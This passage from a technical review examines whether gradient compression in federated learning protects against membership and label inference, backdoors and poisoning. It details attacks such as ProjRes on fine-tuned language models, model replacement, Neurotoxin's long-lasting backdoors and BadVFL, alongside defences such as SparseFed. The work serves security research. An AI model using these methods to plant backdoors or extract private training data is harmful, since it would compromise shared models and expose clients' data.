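In *OLIVE*, Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022) tested whether positions alone are enough for inference when everything else is hidden. Their server adds up the updates inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory is encrypted so that even the operating system cannot read it. Clients send encrypted updates that only the protected program can decrypt. The server's operator cannot read the values but may be able to observe which memory addresses the program uses.

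If clients send full updates, the program goes through every entry in the same order each time, so the memory addresses it accesses reveal nothing. With top-k, the program adds each value it receives to the running total for that position, so the sequence of addresses is a list of the positions the client sent.

The attacker needs this view of the memory, the global model from each round, and some labelled examples of every class. A server that checks the model's accuracy would normally have the last two already. The attack has four steps:

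1. For each class, the server computes the current model's gradient on its own examples of that class and records the top-k positions.
2. It records the positions in the target client's update.
3. It gives each class a score for how well the two sets of positions match. The simplest score is the Jaccard similarity, the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in either. The alternative is a small neural network trained to predict the class from the positions.
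4. If the server knows how many classes the client holds, it picks that many of the highest scores. Otherwise, it sorts the scores into a high group and a low group and picks the high one.

Kato and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients by default, with a tenth taking part in each of three rounds. Most participating clients therefore took part only once, so the attack does not depend on a long record of one client's updates.

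The attack worked better when clients sent fewer entries, although heavier compression makes reconstruction harder. In the CIFAR-100 tests, each client held 2 of the 100 classes and the model had about 200,000 weights. The attack's accuracy was low when clients sent 10% of their entries, about 90% or better at 1.25%, and almost 100% at 0.3%, or roughly 600 entries. Kato and colleagues explain that the entries related to a client's labels become easier to distinguish as sparsity rises. A client that sends 10% of its entries probably includes many that other clients would also send.

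The attacker does not need much data or exact memory addresses. On MNIST, ten labelled examples per digit worked nearly as well as the full test set of 10,000 images. Seeing only which 64-byte block of memory the program used, rather than the exact address, made little difference. The Jaccard score did about as well as the neural networks on every dataset except MNIST.

The server identified a client's complete set of classes less often as the set grew, although its best single guess usually remained correct. All the models were small, with at most about 200,000 weights. The attack would reveal nothing if every client held every class in similar proportions.

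The clients in these tests also kept no error memory. Deep Gradient Compression keeps one and resets each entry to zero once the client sends it, so the same positions would not appear every round. But the entries for the client's own classes should build up again fastest, so a server could probably identify them by counting how often each position appears.

Random-k removes the leak, but rounding the values does not help because it leaves the positions unchanged. Kato and colleagues also designed a way to sum top-k updates that hides the memory accesses.

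In an ordinary top-k system, every message lists its positions openly, so the server can read them without watching memory accesses. But anyone who can read the whole message also has the values, and their signs in the last layer often identify the classes more directly than the positions do. They would learn at least as much from the full update, since the client computes the top-k message from it. The positions therefore matter most when a system encrypts or otherwise hides the values but leaves the positions visible.

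### Why attacks on the finished model barely notice compression

Li and colleagues, who found that compression strongly protected against reconstruction, also tested three membership inference attacks, based on the model's confidence, loss and cross-entropy on a candidate record. The table gives the success rate of the loss attack. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Compression | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
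|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 51.3% | 69.8% |
| PowerSGD, rank 1 | 55.2% | 51.6% | 70.2% |
| Top-k, same size as rank 1 | 54.9% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| PowerSGD, rank 50 | 54.8% | 51.4% | 70.3% |
| Top-k, same size as rank 50 | 55.1% | 51.4% | 69.5% |

Compression made almost no difference to the attacks, except when strong top-k was used on CIFAR-100. These attacks query the finished model and don't use the updates, and a good compressor should produce nearly the same model as uncompressed training. On MNIST, the attack was barely better than guessing even without compression, so compression had little leakage to reduce.

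The drop on CIFAR-100 may reflect weaker learning rather than a privacy benefit. If the model learned less under strong top-k, it would also have fitted its training images less closely. Li and colleagues do not report the models' accuracy, so their results cannot rule this out. They conclude that membership inference may be an unreliable measure of privacy in distributed learning. The results are equally consistent with the narrower conclusion that an attack on the finished model cannot measure what the updates reveal.

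### Membership attacks that use the updates

A server can instead compute the gradient that a candidate record would produce and check whether a client's update points in a similar direction. If the record was in the batch, its gradient is one of the terms in the update. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedMIA*, measure this by the cosine similarity

$$M_k = \frac{\langle u_k, g_x \rangle}{\|u_k\|\,\|g_x\|},$$

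where $u_k$ is client $k$'s update and $g_x$ is the candidate's gradient. They also calculate the similarity for all the other clients, which presumably did not train on that record, and fit a normal distribution to the results after removing outliers. The attack then asks how unusual the target client's similarity is and averages the answer over the rounds.

On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, FedMIA identified 68.7% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other images. An attack that used only the model's loss identified 0.36% at the same false-positive rate. Unlike many reconstruction attacks, FedMIA does not need small batches or a single local step. It became more effective when clients took more passes over their data before sending an update.

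Sparsification did not stop FedMIA. The study scores each defence by combining the model's test error with the attack's success over several settings, with higher scores being better for the clients. For ResNet-18 with sparsification, the score was 0.43 against the loss attack but only 0.30 against FedMIA. The comparison still works when entries are missing, because the product $\langle u_k, g_x \rangle$ is then a sum over the large entries that remain.

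*United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for seven attacks that follow a client or the global model over many rounds. It measures success by the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random training record higher than a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. On CIFAR-100, the seven attacks had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.89 without a defence and from 0.69 to 0.94 with sparsification. The slight rise probably does not mean that sparsification helped the attacker, because the paper reports only the stronger attack from two sparsity rates. The AUCs changed little on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

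The test was mild, however. Only two or five of the ten clients sparsified their updates, at rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Whether those rates mean the share kept or dropped, those clients sent at least a hundred times as many entries as they would have with Deep Gradient Compression.

A stricter test comes from Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*. Clients fine-tune a large language model by training small added layers, called adapters, while the rest of the model stays fixed. Their attack, ProjRes, uses the structure of a linear layer's gradient. If $X$ contains the embeddings entering the layer (one row of numbers per token) and $D$ contains the gradients at its outputs, then

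$$\nabla W = X^\top D.$$

Each column of $\nabla W$ is therefore a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch. The server computes the candidate's embedding and finds the closest linear combination of these columns. If the difference is almost zero, the server concludes that the client trained on that text. The attack needs only one update and no extra training data.

Without compression, ProjRes had an AUC of 1.000 on two of four text datasets with all four models, from BERT to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Its lowest AUC was 0.731, on long film reviews, which put many more tokens in a batch. Deng and colleagues then pruned the gradients of a BERT adapter on CoLA's short sentences, keeping only the largest entries. The middle columns give the AUC for different batch sizes.

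| Entries dropped | 1 sentence | 4 sentences | 16 sentences | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.000 | 0.817 | 0.694 | 90.7% |
| 90% | 0.954 | 0.714 | 0.550 | 89.3% |
| 99% | 0.730 | 0.694 | 0.537 | 87.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.609 | 0.664 | 0.513 | 81.4% |

Without pruning, the AUC for 16 sentences was 1.000 and the model's accuracy was 91.2%. Dropping 90% of the entries therefore came close to stopping the attack on batches of 16 and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but it barely protected a client that trained on one sentence at a time.

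This is the best result for compression in any of these membership tests, but Deng and colleagues did not adapt their attack to pruning and leave attacks that account for a defence to future work. A small example shows how pruning can defeat the unadapted attack. Suppose the batch is a single token with embedding (3, 1, 2), and the layer has two outputs with gradients 2 and −1. The two columns of the layer's gradient are then (6, 2, 4) and (−3, −1, −2). Pruning all but the two largest entries leaves (6, 0, 4) and a column of zeros. The closest ProjRes can then get to the true embedding is (3, 0, 2). This misses by 1, far above the recommended threshold of 0.01, so ProjRes would wrongly classify the token as absent from the batch.

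An attacker who ignores the missing entry would compare (6, 4) with (3, 2) and find an exact match. With more tokens, each column mixes more embeddings, and the attacker needs more surviving entries to test a candidate. An adapted attack should therefore beat the table's results on small batches, but it might still fail on large ones at 99% sparsity.

PowerSGD might offer less protection against ProjRes on small batches. The columns of its factor $P$ are combinations of the columns of $\nabla W$, and therefore of the batch's embeddings. If the number of tokens is at most the rank, $P$ generally keeps all the directions the attack uses. Deng and colleagues did not test low-rank compression.

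ProjRes also becomes unreliable when a batch has more tokens than the layer has outputs (about 384 for the BERT adapter). Error feedback could easily exceed that limit, because its memory would mix many batches into each message. FedMIA has no such limit, and a client that reuses a small dataset keeps adding the same records' gradients to its memory. Error feedback would therefore probably protect less against FedMIA than against ProjRes, but none of these studies tests this.

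The weakness ProjRes exploits can also occur outside adapters. *FISGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against the attack, warns that any trainable, fully connected layer may have it if private representations enter the layer directly and the server can see its gradients.

*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, describes an attack in which a malicious server changes the model to increase its loss on a candidate record. If a client holds that record, its next update will tend to reduce the loss again. The increased loss should also make the record's effect more likely to remain in the update after top-k compression, which sends only the largest gradient entries, because a larger loss usually produces larger entries.

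### When one organisation holds the labels

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different information about the same people. For example, a bank may know customers' incomes, while a car rental company knows which of them had accidents. The rental company wants a model that predicts accidents but does not want the bank to learn who had one.

Each party runs its own part of the model, called a bottom model, and sends the output to the server, which is usually run by the party with the labels. The server combines the outputs into a prediction, computes the loss and sends each party the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Here the private information travels from the server to the clients, and the attacker is a client that wants the labels.

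Fu and colleagues describe a direct attack for systems in which the server simply adds up the clients' outputs. The gradient for an example has only one negative entry, and its position reveals the label, as with the gradient of the output biases in ordinary training. The attack was 100% accurate on every dataset they tried.

Top-k is poorly suited to stopping this attack. The entries sum to zero, so the true class's entry is as large in absolute value as all the others combined. If the server sent only the largest entry for each example, its position alone would reveal the label. The table shows Fu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

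| What the server sends | Model accuracy | Labels inferred correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 50% of entries | 82.6% | 99.3% |
| Largest 25% | 80.5% | 92.5% |
| Largest 10% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| All entries, rounded to 24 intervals | 81.5% | 97.6% |
| All entries, rounded to 6 intervals | 65.8% | 90.9% |
| 50% of entries, with the 2015 scheme's noise and random selection | 82.2% | 38.9% |

Keeping only the largest 10% of entries stopped the attack but left the model no more accurate than guessing. Rounding gave little protection, even when coarse enough to damage the model, because it seldom changes an entry's sign. Plain sign compression would send exactly the information the attack uses, and in preliminary tests it often prevented the model from learning at all. Shokri and Shmatikov's scheme did much better because it adds randomness, although the attacker still inferred almost four times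 as many labels as guessing would.

The other attacks infer labels from the client's bottom model instead of from individual gradients. During training, this model learns to turn the client's data into features that help predict the labels. The client can add a final layer to the model and train it on a few examples whose labels it already knows. With 70 labelled examples, this attack reached an F1 score of 0.76 on a medical image dataset with tens of thousands of training examples. (The F1 score is 1 when there are no missed cases or false alarms.) In an active version, the client scales up its own training steps so that the joint model relies more on the client's bottom model. This raised the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.2% to 84.8%.

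Compression does little against these attacks because they work well if the bottom model learns well. Much the same is true of membership attacks on a finished model. On a set of breast tissue images, the strongest compression lowered the F1 scores of both the active attack and the model by about 0.30. On Criteo, a dataset of numerical and categorical features, compression had no clear effect on either score.

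Later studies agree that this leak is hard to prevent. *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) found that existing defences could stop most label inference attacks but had difficulty with the one that completes the bottom model. *LADSG* (2025) argues that a defence must protect the bottom model and the returned gradients together, because an attacker can combine them.

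*Label Inference Attacks against Node-level Vertical Federated GNNs* (2023) extends label inference attacks to graph networks, which learn from both records and the links between them. Its attack stayed above 70% accuracy on every dataset at 90% compression. Training the server's part of the model separately from the clients' parts was a more promising defense. In preliminary tests, it reduced the attack's accuracy by 26% on average, and the model kept most of its own accuracy.

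## Does sparsification block backdoors and targeted poisoning, or help them?

Sparsification can block backdoors and targeted poisoning when the server decides which weights change and limits the size of each client's update. In the main test of this approach, attackers made the model mislabel 4.6% of the images they had chosen, compared with 100% when the server only limited update size. There is much less evidence about client-side top-k, the version that saves upload traffic, which lets an attacker choose which entries to send.

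### How a malicious client plants a backdoor

The attacker first trains a copy of the global model on both normal and altered examples. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, write this as minimising two losses together:

$$\min_w \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L(x, y; w) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D_p} L(\varphi(x), \tau(y); w)$$

The first sum keeps the model accurate on normal data $D$. In the second sum, $\varphi$ adds the trigger to an example from the set $D_p$, and $\tau$ replaces the example's label with the one the attacker wants. The resulting weights, $w^*$, are backdoored.

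The attacker then has to get these weights into the global model. Averaging over $N$ clients divides its update by $N$, so it multiplies the update by $N$ first. If clients send weight differences $u_k$, the next model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{N}\left[N(w^* - w_t) + \sum_{k\ \text{honest}} u_k\right] = w^* + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k\ \text{honest}} u_k.$$

Late in training, the honest updates are small, so the server ends up with almost exactly the attacker's model, $w^*$. This attack, called model replacement, can succeed in a single round, but the attacker must be able to alter the update directly (Hu, Hu et al., *FAROS*, 2026).

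Norm clipping forces the attacker to spread the attack over many rounds. Suppose $w^* - w_t$ has a norm of 2 and 100 clients take part. The attacker's update, scaled by 100, has a norm of 200, and a clipping limit of 5 shrinks it by a factor of 40. A lone attacker then needs about 40 rounds to move the model the same distance, and honest updates may push it back in the meantime.

Researchers measure an attack's success by attack accuracy, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker wants. In targeted poisoning without a trigger, those inputs are specific, ordinary images that the attacker wants the model to mislabel.

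A few attackers can do a lot of damage if the server has no defence. In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 simulated clients, ten of them malicious. Each round used 100 clients, so only about one round in ten included an attacker. The final model gave the attackers' labels to about 487 of the 500 test images they had chosen, and its overall accuracy fell from 90% to 83%.

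### Letting the server choose which weights change

SparseFed, the defence that Panda and colleagues propose, combines clipping with server-side top-k. Each round has four steps:

1. Clip each client's update to a norm of at most $L$: $\tilde{u}_k = u_k \cdot \min(1, L/\|u_k\|)$.
2. Average the clipped updates and add the average to the server's momentum, $R \leftarrow 0.9R + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \tilde{u}_k$.
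3. Add the momentum to an error memory on the server, $W \leftarrow W + R$.
4. Take the $k$ largest entries, $\Delta = \text{top-}k(W)$, apply only these to the model, and subtract them from the memory.

These are much the same parts as in Deep Gradient Compression, but SparseFed selects entries only after combining all the clients' updates.

The attacker's entries must now be large to reach the top $k$, but clipping caps the norm of its whole update at $L$. If two of 100 clients are malicious and $L$ is 5, their combined contribution to the average has a norm of at most 0.1. Spread evenly, that is about 0.003 per weight over 1,000 weights, or 0.0001 over a million. The attacker can concentrate on a few weights, but those may not be enough to produce the behaviour it wants.

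Top-k sparsification does not block these attacks without norm clipping. When Panda and colleagues removed the clipping, the attackers scaled up their updates until they filled the top $k$, and the model learned all of their false labels.

SparseFed saves no upload traffic, since every client still sends its full update and only the server's reply is sparse. The selection is compatible with secure aggregation because the server needs only the sum of the updates, but secure aggregation prevents the server from checking that each client has respected the norm limit. Panda and colleagues sketch a solution in which each phone sends a cryptographic proof of its update's norm. They estimate that a recent phone could produce the proof in under 30 seconds, but they did not build the system.

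### What the two theorems guarantee

Panda and colleagues also try to prove a limit on the damage. They assume that in every round the attacker can add an error to the combined update with an $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) of at most $\rho$. They then define a certified radius $R(\rho)$, an upper bound on the $\ell_1$ distance between the final poisoned model's weights and those the same training would have produced without an attack.

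The bound also depends on how sensitive gradients are to the weights. If two models are a distance $D$ apart, no entry of their gradients may differ by more than $cD$. This matters because a small change in round 1 alters every honest gradient in round 2, and the difference can grow from there. With $\Lambda$ as the sum of the learning rates over all rounds and $d$ as the number of weights, the first theorem gives the radius for ordinary training:

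$$R(\rho) = \Lambda\,(1 + dc)^{\Lambda}\,\rho$$

The second covers training in which only $k$ entries change per round:

$$R(\rho) = \Lambda\,(1 + wc)^{\Lambda}\,(\rho + 2\gamma), \qquad w = \min(d, 2k)$$

Here $\gamma$ bounds the $\ell_1$ difference between the sparse update and the full one. The factor of 2 in $2k$ arises because the poisoned run and the clean run may each change a different set of $k$ weights. With 7 million parameters and $k = 1{,}000$, the main term in the base shrinks by a factor of

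$$\frac{d}{2k} = \frac{7{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000} = 3{,}500.$$

The bound is still far too large to certify a real model, because it grows exponentially with $\Lambda$. For a one-layer classifier, Panda and colleagues calculate that $c$ is 1/4, which makes the base of the exponential term 501 with sparsification. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the learning rate rose to 0.2 and fell again over 2,400 rounds, so $\Lambda$ was about 240. Even with the one-layer value of $c$, the exponential term is about $10^{648}$, while the distance they measured between the poisoned and clean models was about 31,000.

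The published proof also contains a mistake. For each round's learning rate $\lambda$, it replaces the factor $1 + wc\lambda$ with $(1 + wc)^{\lambda}$, which is a valid upper bound only if $\lambda$ is at least 1. A counterexample is a model with a single weight whose gradient is $-100$ times that weight, so $c$ is 100. After two rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, the theorem bounds the distance at about $0.5\rho$. But an attacker who adds $\rho$ to the gradient in both rounds moves the weight by $0.1\rho$ and then by another $1.1\rho$, for a total of $1.2\rho$. Replacing $(1 + wc)^{\Lambda}$ with $e^{wc\Lambda}$ fixes the proof. This makes the bound even larger, but sparsification still has an advantage because $w$ is now in the exponent.

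Another difficulty is that the server clips the ordinary ($\ell_2$) norm, while the theorem limits the $\ell_1$ norm. Panda and colleagues set $\rho$ to the share of malicious clients times $L$, which is $0.02 \times 5 = 0.1$. But the $\ell_1$ norm of a vector with 7 million entries can be $\sqrt{7{,}000{,}000}$, or about 2,600, times its $\ell_2$ norm, so $\rho$ would have to be about 265 to cover every attack that passes the clipping step.

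The added sparsification error is larger than that. Panda and colleagues show that $\gamma$ is at most

$$2L\sqrt{d}\,\frac{\omega}{1 - \omega},$$

where $\omega$ is the share of the update's $\ell_1$ norm that top-k leaves behind. If top-k leaves behind half, $2\gamma$ is about 53,000, or 200 times the attacker's own term. They acknowledge that sparsification worsens the bound for a single round and helps only by limiting how errors spread from one round to the next. The theorems give a reason to expect some protection, but the evidence that it is large comes from experiments.

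### What SparseFed blocked, and what it cost

The main experiments simulate federated learning on phones. For CIFAR-10, each of the 10,000 clients held five images, all of one class. Each round used 100 clients, of which two on average were malicious. The malicious clients colluded by sending identical updates, and tried to make the model assign false labels to 500 test images. FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, had 35,000 simulated clients that each took part once, and 1,000 attackers tried to make the model classify every 7 as a 1. The table gives attack accuracy, and the server clipped updates in every row.

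| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | Training failed |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | Training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.86% |

Trimmed mean and Bulyan are robust aggregation rules that discard outlying values or updates. Bulyan identifies outliers by their distance from the other updates, so malicious updates are less likely to be discarded if they are identical.

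On CIFAR-10, SparseFed brought the attack close to chance. A model with 80% accuracy mislabels a fifth of images even without an attack, and if those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2.2% of the chosen images would receive the attacker's label by accident. But another table by Panda and colleagues, apparently for the same number of clients and attackers, lists an attack accuracy of 25.6% with SparseFed and 92.6% with Bulyan. The lower SparseFed figure may come from runs in which clients sent plain gradients instead of weight differences. In a separate comparison, sending plain gradients reduced SparseFed's attack accuracy by 20 points, to 5.6%. SparseFed did much better than the other defences in both tables, but the exact margin is uncertain.

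The protection also costs accuracy. These are the CIFAR-10 results with no attackers present:

| Defence | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Clipping alone | 88.0% |
| SparseFed, $k = 50{,}000$ | 87.0% |
| SparseFed, $k = 5{,}000$ | 83.2% |
| SparseFed, $k = 1{,}000$ | 79.8% |

Panda and colleagues summarise the cost as no more than 1%, which fits only a comparison between $k = 50{,}000$ and clipping alone. The attack results come from a smaller $k$. The main text gives $k$ as 1,000 for CIFAR-10, while the appendix gives 5,000 for most experiments. The 4.6% therefore goes with a loss of roughly 7 to 10 points, not 3. (For FEMNIST, the two values are 40,000 and apparently 400,000.)

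A loss of this size is not surprising, because at $k = 1{,}000$ the server makes at most 2.4 million changes to individual weights in 2,400 rounds, so it can change at most about 37% of the network's 6.6 million weights. A model that learns less about its main task may also learn less from the attackers. When Panda and colleagues used clipping alone, without momentum, attack accuracy fell to the same 4.6%, and test accuracy fell to 53.1%. SparseFed kept test accuracy far higher, but slower learning may account for part of its protection.

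The best evidence that a larger $k$ also works comes from a variant based on FetchSGD, in which clients upload count sketches and the server picks the top $k$ after adding them. This cuts communication tenfold. Panda and colleagues set $k = 50{,}000$ and looked for the strongest attack that lowered test accuracy by no more than about five points. With 100 attackers among the 10,000 clients, their result corresponds to the attack succeeding on about 25 of the 500 chosen images, compared with about 250 under clipping alone. This test had half as many attackers as the main test, and the clients sent plain gradients, which helps the defence. Each client also clips its own gradient before making the sketch. A malicious client could skip that step, so the server would have to estimate the norm from the sketch and enforce the limit itself.

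In one further test, the attacker knew which $k$ weights the server was about to change and put its whole update there, but gained almost nothing. In another, attackers used model replacement to make a word-prediction model trained on Reddit posts complete "people in Athens are" with "rude". The model learned this backdoor slightly faster with SparseFed than with clipping alone, but also lost it much faster once the attackers left.

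### Why client-side top-k lacks this protection

Under client-side top-k, each client chooses which $k$ entries of its update to send before the server averages the updates. A malicious client can send whichever $k$ entries serve its backdoor. The server cannot check this choice because it never sees the rest of the update, and it applies every entry it receives. Clipping still limits the update's norm, but the attacker can concentrate the full permitted norm on those $k$ entries.

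The attacker's values will also tend to arrive unopposed. If 100 clients each send 0.1% of their entries, at positions that barely overlap, the probability that none of the other 99 sends a value for a given weight is

$$0.999^{99} \approx 0.91.$$

Once the attack has moved a weight, honest clients' gradients may begin to push it back. Under Deep Gradient Compression, however, clients typically store these corrections locally for hundreds of rounds before sending them, so a persistent attacker may be able to stay ahead of the corrections.

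Error feedback can even help an attacker who follows the protocol and changes only its training data, because it preserves small harmful signals as well as useful ones. Suppose the poisoned examples push a weight by 0.002 in every round, and the client sends only entries of at least 0.5. Without error feedback, the client would never send this push. Error feedback adds up the unsent pushes in memory, so the client sends the full 0.5 after 250 rounds. Gradients from ordinary batches vary in sign and partly cancel in the memory, while a backdoor's push may keep the same direction throughout.

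SparseFed's server also keeps a memory in which small updates accumulate. But this memory sums updates from all clients, so honest updates can cancel a malicious one before it reaches the model. Covenant-72B limits the size of updates as SparseFed does, but it uses client-side top-k, so the clients choose which weights to update instead of the server.

### Hiding a backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change

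Most backdoors fade after the attackers leave, because honest updates keep changing the weights that hold them. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, found a simple way for attackers to slow this down. Ashwinee Panda, SparseFed's first author, is also an author of this attack, which turns the logic of top-k around. The malicious client does the following:

1. It works out the combined update from the previous round, which it can see from the change in the global model.
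2. It finds the largest few per cent of the entries in that update. Honest clients will probably change these weights again.
3. It trains on its poisoned data but sets its own gradient to zero at those entries, so the backdoor has to form in the remaining weights.

A few entries account for most of a gradient's norm, so an attacker can avoid the weights those entries update and still have nearly the whole network to use.

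Zhang and colleagues measure a backdoor's durability by its lifespan, the number of rounds after the last attack for which attack accuracy stays above 50%. In the tests below, one client was malicious in each round of the attack, and the server always clipped updates.

| Task | Rounds of attack | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 10 clients per round | 40 | 11 | 67 |
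| Reddit, 10 clients per round | 80 | 44 | 197 |
| Reddit, 100 clients per round | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 116 | 279 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 943 | 1,723 |

In the Reddit test with 100 clients per round, the attackers sent 150 of the 300,000 updates. Neurotoxin helped most when ordinary backdoors faded quickly. A backdoor triggered by a single common word lasted 122 rounds with Neurotoxin and 32 without it. In tests on film reviews and on GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, ordinary backdoors already lasted so long that Neurotoxin added little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that backdoors are generally harder to erase from larger models.

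If the attacker avoids too many of the influential weights, the backdoor never becomes strong enough to last. With one set of Reddit triggers, the ordinary attack had a lifespan of 78 rounds. Avoiding the top 3% of entries raised this to 187 rounds, but avoiding 15% reduced it to 22 and avoiding 45% reduced it to one.

These results may not carry over well. *BackFed*, a later benchmark by Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), reports that the Neurotoxin experiments trained and tested the backdoor on the same data. It also finds that Neurotoxin's advantage depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset. When each attacker had its own data, the updates pointed in different directions and reached more of the weights that honest clients use, which made the backdoor easier to forget.

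In Zhang and colleagues' Reddit test, SparseFed weakened Neurotoxin but did not stop it, and Neurotoxin's backdoor still outlasted the ordinary one. SparseFed should be hard for Neurotoxin to beat, because the server applies only the largest entries of the combined update and the attacker avoids those entries. The server's error memory may explain why the attack survived. Few honest clients change the weights that the attacker has chosen, so little cancels the attacker's contribution, which can build up in the memory until it reaches the top $k$.

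Other attacks have since got through SparseFed without avoiding the busy weights. *FTA* (2023) trains a generator to make faint triggers that differ from image to image. Of the attacks it compares on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, only FTA and Neurotoxin succeeded against SparseFed. *FTA* attributes this to the backdoor changing the same weights as honest updates, so the server keeps the malicious changes along with the honest ones. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) gives a similar explanation for its own attack, whose updates need not be small and so may survive the selection.

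Server-side top-k therefore removes backdoors whose update entries are small and scattered. It is less effective against attackers whose updates resemble honest ones, or who slowly build up a change in weights that nobody else is updating.

### Reversing updates on which clients disagree

A server can also judge each weight by how many clients' updates move it in the same direction. Robust learning rate (RLR), one of the defences in Dao and colleagues' benchmark, sums the signs of the clients' updates for each weight. If the size of the sum reaches a threshold, the server takes a normal step; otherwise, it moves the weight in the opposite direction. For example, with ten clients and a threshold of 4, eight positive signs and two negative ones sum to 6, so the weight goes up. Six positive signs and four negative ones sum to only 2, so the weight goes down. This should remove a backdoor that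 depends on weights where only the attackers agree.

Dao and colleagues tested RLR with 10% of clients malicious. The table gives the average attack success over the last 30 rounds of the attack, with plain averaging and with RLR.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, averaging | CIFAR-10, RLR | FEMNIST, averaging | FEMNIST, RLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch on the image | 58.2% | 11.3% | 65.2% | 0.2% |
| Rare, unusual images | 46.6% | 2.8% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
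| A3FL, an optimised patch | 96.9% | 64.5% | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| IBA, a trained trigger generator | 100.0% | 60.8% | 97.6% | 73.9% |

These averages make RLR look better than it is. On CIFAR-10, all four attacks reached 100% success at some point under RLR. On FEMNIST, a model trained with RLR and no attackers had an accuracy of 27.9%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging, so the attack figures may be low partly because the model had learned little.

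No method of filtering updates is likely to stop IBA completely. Its trigger fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before the attackers had sent any poisoned updates, because the generator finds patterns that the model already mistakes for the target class. The model learns these mistakes from honest training, so sparsification cannot remove them.

RLR also works poorly with client-side top-k. If 100 clients each send 0.1% of their entries, a given weight receives a value about once every ten rounds. The sign count would almost never reach a useful threshold, and the server would reverse nearly everything the clients sent. With signSGD, every client sends the sign of every entry, so the server has all the signs it needs for the count.

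### Direct tests under compression

Few experiments seem to have planted backdoors while honest clients used Deep Gradient Compression or another client-side top-k method. Li and colleagues studied PowerSGD and top-k but left backdoors to future work.

The closest test is in *SAB* (2024), which uses steganography to hide invisible triggers in images. Honest clients send only the largest 5% of their gradient entries, while the attacker sends the smallest 95% of its own, so the backdoor forms mostly in weights that honest clients seldom update. *SAB* reports that this made the attack somewhat more successful and the backdoor longer-lasting, contrary to its expectation that sparse updates would give some protection against typical backdoors. A server could easily block this version by rejecting any message with more than 5% of the entries. An attacker who kept to that limit could still target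 weights that honest clients seldom update, but would have to fit the backdoor into a much smaller message each round.

Reducing the number of weights in the model does not seem to be enough to block backdoors either. *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested clients that train a pruned network, in which most weights are permanently removed, so the model is compressed as well as its gradients. The pruned networks were as vulnerable to backdoors as full ones.

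There is more direct evidence from vertical federated learning, where defenders hope that compressing the gradients the server returns will hide the information an attacker without labels needs. *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (2020) used the sparsification method from Deep Gradient Compression for this purpose, after Zhu and colleagues reported that pruning stopped gradient inversion.

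Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, tested pruning against a stronger attack, BadVFL. The attacker has no labels but knows one training example that belongs to its target class. It must find more examples of that class, because a trigger works only if the model learns to associate it with the target label. The attack has three steps:

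1. For a few examples in each batch, the attacker submits the known example's features in place of the real ones.
2. It compares the gradients that come back with the known example's gradient. If their cosine similarity is above 0.6, it assumes that the two examples have the same label.
3. It gives the examples it has found features from random other examples and adds the trigger. The trigger is then the only thing in the attacker's data that consistently goes with the target label.

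BadVFL poisoned 1% of the training data and achieved attack success rates of 93% to 99% on four datasets, while lowering normal accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points.

Xuan and colleagues pruned the smallest entries of the returned gradients at several levels. The attack stayed highly effective on CIFAR-10, breast tissue images and film reviews. On ImageNet, pruning stopped the attack but also ruined the model's accuracy.

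Pruning fails here for much the same reason that it failed to hide labels in other attacks on vertical systems. Examples of the same class produce similar gradients, with their largest entries in the same places, so the gradients remain similar after pruning. If two such gradients are (4, −3, 0.5, 0.2) and (4.2, −2.8, 0.3, 0.4), their cosine similarity is 0.997, and keeping only the two entries of each that are largest in magnitude raises it to 0.998.

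## Does compression make it harder to filter out malicious clients?

Compression makes malicious clients harder to filter out when the server compares the compressed messages directly, because honest messages then look less alike. The server can avoid most of this problem by keeping a running estimate of each client's gradient and comparing the estimates, or by making all clients send the same entries of their gradients. Several methods that do this provably reach about the same final accuracy as robust training without compression. But their tests used much smaller models and milder compression than those in Deep Gradient Compression.

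The attackers in this section want to ruin the model generally rather than plant a backdoor. Crude attacks send random noise or the honest clients' average gradient with its sign reversed. A subtler attack, A Little Is Enough, estimates the mean and standard deviation of each gradient entry across the honest clients, then sends a value slightly to one side of the mean. Inner product manipulation sends a small negative multiple of the honest average.

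### Noise that an average removes and a median keeps

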